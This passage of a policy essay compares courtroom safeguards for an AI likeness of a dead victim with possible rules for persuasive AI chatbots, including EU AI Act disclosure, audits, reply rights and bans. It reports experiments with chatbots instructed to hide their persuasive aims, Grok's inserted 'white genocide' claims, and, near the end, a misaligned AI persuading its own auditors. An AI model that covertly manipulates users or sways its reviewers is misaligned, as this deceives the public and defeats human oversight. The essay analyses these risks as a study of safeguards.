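These figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a likeness like Pelkey's. The video contained few checkable claims, and any effect it had came from who seemed to be speaking and how he made people feel. Even in text, facts may work better on opinions than on behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior, but according to Hackenburg and colleagues, that research found fact-filled conversations less effective at getting people to act.

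Experiments outside court also give some reason to doubt that video or an avatar always persuades better than text. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched an AI-made video of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie recounting his or her life, or read the same words as text. Readers became more absorbed in the story than viewers, which led them to find it more credible. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their future self by text, voice or avatar, and all three raised hope by similar amounts.

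Nobody in the first experiment was mourning Einstein, so a likeness that a family presents of someone the court has just heard about could have a different effect. The text was also in the first person, so it attributed the words to Einstein just as the video did. A rule that restricted only video would still allow text to attribute words to a person in this way.

### Advance notice

Notice of an exhibit gives the other side time to prepare, which Horcasitas's lawyer did not have. A member of the public talking to an AI has no lawyer, so the nearest equivalent is a warning before the conversation starts. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required one such warning, that the chatbot is an AI.

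Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice in the week before the duty took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The conversation moved opinion by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

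The label probably failed because, even without it, at least 98 percent of people knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions, by contrast, gave people information they didn't have. Gallegos and colleagues' labels on written arguments had been equally ineffective.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, is less encouraging. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from a slight strengthening to a loss of about 6 points out of roughly 11, so it does not rule out a reduction like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. A general warning about persuasion also reveals less than a written order to conceal the persuasion.

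A useful notice for a campaign's chatbot would therefore include the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The EU's political advertising rules, Regulation 2024/900, come closer to this than Article 50 does because they require advertisers to identify political ads and name the sponsor. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that these rules do not govern chatbots. Someone would also have to check that the published instructions are the real ones, since a campaign could easily post a harmless version.

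### A named and accountable speaker

Witnesses speak under their own names, can be questioned, and can be punished for lying. The disclosure in the Pelkey video did not name an author.

Article 50 of the AI Act has the same gap. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, anyone who uses AI to make a "deep fake" must disclose that the content is artificial, but doesn't have to credit whoever wrote the words. The Act uses "deep fake" more broadly than usual, to include content whose maker openly says it is artificial. For artistic, satirical or fictional works, a discreet disclosure is enough.

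The European Commission's guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), an agent must reveal that it is artificial and whom it acts for. A similar rule for likenesses of the dead would be easy to write.

There is already a need for such a safeguard. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) describes how two activist groups made AI voice recordings of school shooting victims in February 2024 to press Congress to act on gun violence. On TikTok, other people had made AI versions of dead or missing children narrate disturbing details of what had happened to them. *Artificially Alive*, an analysis of 50 such recreations, treats the political use of victims of violence as one of three main types, often in the form of "posthumous testimonies".

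AI likenesses of the dead may also give advice. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) examines chatbots that apply a dead expert's supposed judgment to new problems, and who should be responsible for what they recommend. Users see the expert's name on the advice, even though the people who write the chatbot's instructions shape it.

The missing safeguard is a credit that stays with the file when other people copy and share it. Article 50 already requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI output. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, older systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply, and breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The same marks could carry an author's name, with a visible version for viewers. But if the Arizona panel was right about disclaimers, a credit would reduce the misattribution but not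 eliminate it.

### Someone who looks first

A judge can inspect an exhibit before the jury sees it, which matters because people find it hard to disregard what they have already seen. But nobody could read every chatbot reply in advance. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could instead repeatedly give a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers have become more political.

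In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Auditors would catch something that crude almost immediately, but the public noticed it without an audit. A chatbot that favored one party only when a user asked how to vote would be much harder to detect without regular tests. Auditors do have one advantage over Judge Lang, because they won't be making the decision and so it matters less if the material moves them.

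Auditors would also need a standard. Judges have Rule 403's test of unfair prejudice, but there is no agreed equivalent for a conversation about tax policy. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible standard by comparing how people's views change after talking to a model with how views changed in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. A model that consistently pushed people in a different direction would deserve a closer look. But the comparison assumes that the polls moved views in the right direction, and it works only for subjects on which a deliberative poll has been held.

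### Reply and limits on length

In Kahhale and colleagues' sentencing experiments, a statement from the defendant more than offset one from the victim. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no one to present the other side, and an opposing campaign will not know what the chatbot said.

A second chatbot might supply the opposing side's reply. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot that opposed their view changed their opinions more than people who talked to two other kinds of chatbot. The researchers were preparing people for a discussion with another person, so they did not test whether an opposing chatbot can undo earlier persuasion. A campaign's chatbot could at least link to the answer from the campaign's opponents. European broadcasting rules similarly give a right of reply to people whose reputations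 were damaged by false statements in a program.

A full reply to a persuasive AI would be long. In the debater experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so a reply that addressed five would leave about 32 unanswered. Courts avoid this problem partly by limiting the length of submissions.

Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its claims to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 percent. A milder limit may not reduce persuasion at all. In *Just the Facts*, asking for short replies halved the word count and removed about a third of the claims, with no detectable loss of persuasion. A limit strict enough to work would also remove accurate information that people might want, and a campaign could get around it by starting more conversations.

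Some judges refuse added music or childhood montages, and a website could do the same for AI-generated likenesses. It could also limit their length, but the person depicted would still appear to be speaking under either rule.

### Reasons and appeal

Judges give reasons partly so that a higher court can find their mistakes, as the Arizona panel did from Lang's remarks. This safeguard does not carry over to voters, who do not have to explain their votes and should not have to.

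The record could instead cover the persuader. A company could keep dated copies of a chatbot's instructions so investigators could find out who changed them and when. Keeping the conversations as well would make an investigation easier but also create risks. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts because these often contained personal data, and because anyone who had transcripts labelled with their effects could use them to train a more persuasive model.

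The EU's Digital Services Act provides a partial counterpart to a court appeal. A platform that removes a user's post generally has to give its reasons and let the user contest the decision. This helps someone whose likeness of a dead relative is removed, but it does much less for someone a chatbot has misled, because there may be no decision to contest.

An appeals court can also order a new sentencing, as the Arizona panel did. Nobody can rerun an election for the people a chatbot misled, and their votes would still count even if most of the effect might have faded by the following spring.

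### What the law bans outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by prohibiting certain practices. The ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under *Article 5*, the ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behavior by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that significant harm must be likely, particularly to health or finances. The law firm Freshfields reports that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

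Like the rule on unfair prejudice, Article 5 is meant to separate improper influence from influence in general, but its threshold is much higher. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed to hide its purpose, which looks deceptive, but it is hard to call a changed opinion about a policy a significant harm to anyone's health or finances. The ban would apply much more clearly to a criminal who copied a dead man's voice to ask his widow for money.

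Article 5 would probably not prohibit a video like Pelkey's, even in Europe. A longer prison term is a serious harm, but it would be hard to accuse a family of purposeful deception when the video opens with a statement that it is AI-made.

The newest ban, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies directly to likenesses. It prohibits AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on December 2, 2026, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day. A company whose system could foreseeably produce such images must build in reasonable safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse requests, which act as a kind of gatekeeper. But the ban on intimate images covers only realistic nudity and sexual activity, so it would not cover a likeness of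 a fully dressed man talking about forgiveness.

American law on digital replicas often protects the family. A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1836, lets those who hold the rights to a dead celebrity's likeness sue over an unauthorized replica in a film or sound recording. Such a law can stop a studio from recreating an actor against his children's wishes. It would not have helped Horcasitas, who objected to a likeness that the victim's family had made.

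### Where a court is a poor model

Courts have strict rules partly because the judge or jury cannot leave, whereas people can stop using a chatbot. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment was restrained, but its users still rated it as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it. Companies therefore have some reason to hold back, because they could lose customers, while a family addressing a judge has no such reason. This gives only weak protection to people who never notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

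A court also knows who the audience is, who opposes the exhibit and when the decision is due. An online message may reach a million people who will make different decisions at different times, and there may be no one with an interest in answering it. Requiring notice to the other side makes little sense when, for example, a chatbot is discussing the existence of God with a user, because there is no opposing party to notify.

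The most serious difference is the effect on freedom of speech. If a judge excludes a family's video, the family can still post it online, so the ruling limits only what the judge considers. If a government removes the same video from the internet, the family can hardly show it to the public. Courts can object that an exhibit moves people more than it informs them, but if governments applied that objection to public speech, it would also cover most protest songs.

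EU lawmakers accepted that even their ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression. They defended it as closely tailored because it exempts images made with consent and applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people. It would be much harder to defend a ban on likenesses that are only moving or misleading in the same way. A duty to name the author and state the purpose is easier to justify, because the message can still circulate.

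The stricter safeguards fit decisions that already have a procedure, such as a planning hearing or a company's review of whether its own AI system is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system with the wrong goals could try to persuade its auditors. The reviewers could limit the system to short written answers, assign someone to argue the opposite case, record their reasons and let a second group reconsider the decision. None of this would raise a free speech problem, since a company is entitled to restrict its own software's output.
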